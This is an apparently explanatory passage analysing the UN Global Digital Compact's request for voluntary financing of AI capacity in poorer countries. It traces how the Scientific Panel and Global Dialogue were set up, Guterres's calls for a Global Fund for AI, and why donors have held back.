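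The Compact's emphasis on private and philanthropic money was the hardest condition to satisfy. Because private investors rarely finance tier 0 and tier 1 countries, Guterres concludes that public investment is essential to establish the minimum AI capacity. Foundations and companies can donate, and bond investors can lend if donor governments repay them, but he does not expect investors to risk their own capital in the least prepared countries. Velasco and colleagues largely agree about the early stage, but they see more room for loans to governments. Their example is Rwanda, which relied heavily on cheap public loans for its digital infrastructure and built its national data centre through a joint venture with Korea Telecom.

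A more basic objection is that poor countries may have better uses for the money. Velasco and colleagues, who favour investing, describe the concern that AI spending could divert money from health, education and basic infrastructure, where returns may be more predictable. They also describe the argument that a country that waits may be able to buy the same technology for less. Guterres had already argued in his report that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades. His argument is stronger for skills and rules, which take years to develop and help a government buy well later, than for hardware, which a country can buy when prices have fallen.

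Neither side has much evidence yet. Velasco and colleagues found no systematic published research on which kinds of financing build AI capacity in low-income countries. Guterres's estimate that the fund could move countries up a tier in two to four years is therefore a projection, which he supports mainly with examples from global health.

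## How does the request relate to the Compact's other AI commitments, and what has come of it?

The financing request is the last of the Compact's commitments on AI, and several of the others depend on money that states did not promise. Under the Compact's AI objective, states also agreed to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) assesses the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a recurring meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The table lists the main commitments in the order they appear in the Compact.

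| Subject | What states agreed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | "commit to" establish it within the UN, with balanced geographic representation | the General Assembly |
| Global Dialogue | "commit to" start it, in the margins of existing UN meetings | the General Assembly |
| Standards | "call on" standards bodies to develop compatible AI standards | standards bodies |
| Capacity-building partnerships | "encourage" partnerships on training, computing, open models and open data | nobody in particular |
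| Existing mechanisms | "will leverage" UN and other mechanisms for AI capacity building | states |
| North–South and South–South cooperation | "will promote" cooperation on data sets, affordable computing and local solutions | states |
| Financing | "request" voluntary financing options | the Secretary-General |

The commitments on partnerships and cooperation cover much of what the Advisory Body wanted its fund to pay for, but they don't specify who would pay. South–South cooperation, in which developing countries help one another, could provide some of this without new aid from rich countries. A government that opposes a new fund can cite the promise to use existing mechanisms, which comes two paragraphs before the financing request.

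The Compact's closing part returns to financing in a paragraph about the whole agreement. It calls on governments to give more development aid to digital and data projects and invites companies and philanthropists to consider pledges. This is stronger than the request for AI financing in one respect, because it asks governments for money. But it reserves nothing for AI, so a government could comply by paying for rural broadband.

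### Capacity and a voice in the talks

The Compact's AI objective opens by calling for the "full and equal representation of all countries" in AI governance. In the United Nations report of July 2025, Guterres argues that countries need the minimum AI capacity before they can take a meaningful part in governance. A national AI centre, for example, could represent the country in work on international standards. He describes effective participation in governance talks as a feature of tier 1, the level his fund would help countries reach. Countries without this capacity risk becoming only consumers of technology designed elsewhere.

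Guterres gives no evidence for the link, and capacity is clearly not a condition for attending. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. About 79 UN member states had a national AI strategy in 2024, so at least roughly half of the delegations came from countries without one that year.

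The argument is about what delegates can do once they are in the room. At the opening of the Global Dialogue, El Salvador's ambassador, who co-chaired it with Estonia's, said that effective participation also takes skills, infrastructure, institutions and financing, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Skills seem the most important of these for negotiating. An official with the right training can argue over a testing standard without a national data centre, although running the tests would take some computing. The link to participation is therefore a better argument for the cheaper parts of the fund than for its hardware.

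The new bodies could arguably also make up for some missing capacity. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members, Guterres (2026) said that the panel's work would let all member states engage on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity". This is in tension with his earlier report, though the two claims are partly compatible. A shared scientific assessment can help a health ministry understand the risks of diagnostic AI, but not whether a particular product works on its own patients and in their language.

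### A negotiation for the bodies, a report for the money

States asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead talks on how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. The Assembly would then adopt the terms. States had already committed to creating both bodies, so they were negotiating over design. The Compact provided no negotiators or draft decision for AI financing. Any state could still have proposed a resolution to create the fund, but nobody was assigned to produce one.

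The earlier drafts treated the panel and the fund more alike. In Rev.1, both names covered "AI and emerging technologies", and in Rev.2 the co-facilitators narrowed both to AI. The fund disappeared from the draft in July 2024, but the adopted text kept the panel as a firm commitment, even though the paragraphs on AI governance were among those that drew the most substantial complaints that month. Leaving the panel's size and working methods to later talks may have made it easier to accept.

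Procedure is only part of the explanation. States also asked the Secretary-General only for a proposal to establish the new UN digital office, and that office now exists. But it took over the activities and resources of an existing envoy's office, while the AI fund had no such base and needed at least a billion dollars from donors who had not yet agreed that it should exist.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue take shape

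The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, eleven months after adopting the Compact. It set the panel's size at 40 experts, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel presents annual reports to the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*.

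Rich and poor countries both welcomed the resolution, but they understood capacity building differently. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it had given up its core priorities, including robust capacity building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the two bodies would themselves build capacity by sharing knowledge and pooling experience. On the EU's view, the resolution already delivered some capacity building at little cost, while the G77's statement implies that most of it was still to come.

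The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. They presented a preliminary report on 6 July, the opening day of the first Global Dialogue, and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). The panel's mandate is strictly scientific, and it is not supposed to prescribe policy (UN Innovation Network, *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*). It can therefore document how far poorer countries lag behind, but recommending a new fund would be outside its role.

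These bodies are much cheaper than a fund. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and the first Global Dialogue shared its week in Geneva with ITU's existing AI for Good summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes this arrangement to the resolution. Even so, the UN's digital office, which supports both bodies, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part*. The office may therefore compete with the AI fund for the same donors.

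### The fund after July 2025

It is unclear whether the General Assembly debated Guterres's financing report, which he submitted about two months before the 79th session ended. A year later he was still promising the Assembly recommendations for a fund, so the Assembly had evidently not created one by then. The United Nations tracking page lists only one milestone, the report's submission, so by that measure the work was complete before anyone had contributed money.

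The Assembly had a good opportunity to take up the fund in December 2025, when it reviewed 20 years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's founding conference on digital development. States adopted the outcome document by consensus on 17 December, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* repeats the Compact's language on partnerships and existing mechanisms almost word for word in its section on AI, but it does not repeat the financing request. Neither that section nor the one on finance mentions an AI fund or Guterres's report.

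States did ask for two smaller steps on AI capacity and digital finance:

- A working group of UN agencies was to map the UN's existing AI capacity building and fill gaps, for example with a fellowship for government officials, and report to the first Global Dialogue.
- ITU was to set up an internal task force on financing digital development in poorer countries. Its recommendations are due in 2027, and it must also monitor financial commitments.

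ITU has to do this "within existing resources", and the task force covers digital development in general. It could recommend money for AI, but it does not have to consider the Global Fund for AI. In the same document, states made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, and asked the Secretary-General for a plan to fund it sustainably. So they were willing to discuss stable funding for a digital institution, at least one that had existed for almost two decades.

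Guterres then appealed directly to political leaders and companies. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he called for a $3 billion fund (Patel, 2026, *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity*), the top of the range in his report. UN News reports that he warned that many countries would otherwise be "logged out" of the AI age and told companies that wider use of AI would benefit them too. Its account of the speech mentions no pledges, and no donor appears to have publicly committed money to the fund since.

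Guterres raised the fund again when he opened the Global Dialogue on 6 July. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. The fund's target would be about 0.6 per cent of that private total. He promised to submit his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly "shortly", as The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* also reported. It is unclear whether he has done so.

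The Global Dialogue could not settle the matter itself. Estonia's co-chair described its aim as understanding differences and finding convergence. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* lists a Dialogue theme whose wording on capacity comes from the Compact's promise to use existing mechanisms. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the co-chairs later reported convergence on the need for sustained investment and for building "capacity, not access alone". It remains undecided who will pay for that investment.

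### Help in kind and regional money

In-kind contributions have made more progress than the fund. In his 2025 report, Guterres invited states to create centres for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity and to offer them to a UN-supported network, which would help coordinate in-kind contributions from universities, companies and governments. By July 2026, more than 20 states had nominated centres. IPS's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that China is among the countries that have agreed to contribute.

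Joining the network is easier for a government than paying into a pooled fund, because it can nominate a centre it already runs, keep control of the budget and choose what to share. For a country without its own computing or specialists, the network's value depends on what the centres offer, which the number of nominations does not show.

Money is also moving through regional channels. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). In the near term, this may help those countries more than a global fund that does not yet exist, but it does not help the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that Guterres feared other funds would not reach.

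One of those states, Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists pay for shared regional pools of graphics processors, so that every country could get a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing document urged these groups and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. The UN's existing funding leaves a gap in regional computing, because the Joint SDG Fund does not support cross-border projects. But the Bridgetown document, like the Compact, is an appeal to donors. At the summit, Guterres asked states for a framework on AI risks within a year.

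### Why governments support the fund or hold back

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for the fund from the developing countries' side. It asks governments to establish the fund as part of wider access to finance for AI infrastructure, and to move from declarations to financed, auditable outcomes. It argues that without their own capabilities, developing countries will become more dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. A fund would help with the financing, but it would reduce dependence only if it paid for skills and systems that those countries control.

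Governments as a group seem to care about capacity building. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers gathered before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked it first, while most other groups, including the private sector, ranked safety first (Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*). This is awkward because the request for money is aimed mainly at companies and philanthropy. However, a ranking of topics for a UN meeting is only weak evidence of what anyone would pay for.

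No donor has publicly stated a clearer objection than the EU did in 2024. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was speaking about governance, and a voluntary fund would not control AI, but his remark makes a large American contribution to a new UN institution for AI look unlikely. In the same debate, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports both speeches. Macron's goal is close to that of the fund's supporters, but a government with that goal could still prefer to spend through its own programmes.

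### The high-level review

States decided in the Compact to review it at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The review will assess progress against all five objectives, so AI financing falls within its scope. The President of the Assembly has to appoint two co-facilitators during the current 81st session to lead talks on how the meeting will work. The second Global Dialogue, planned for May 2027 in New York, and the ITU task force's recommendations should come before the review.

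The Secretary-General must write the progress report on which states will base the review. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will write it. The successor may not share his commitment to a fund.
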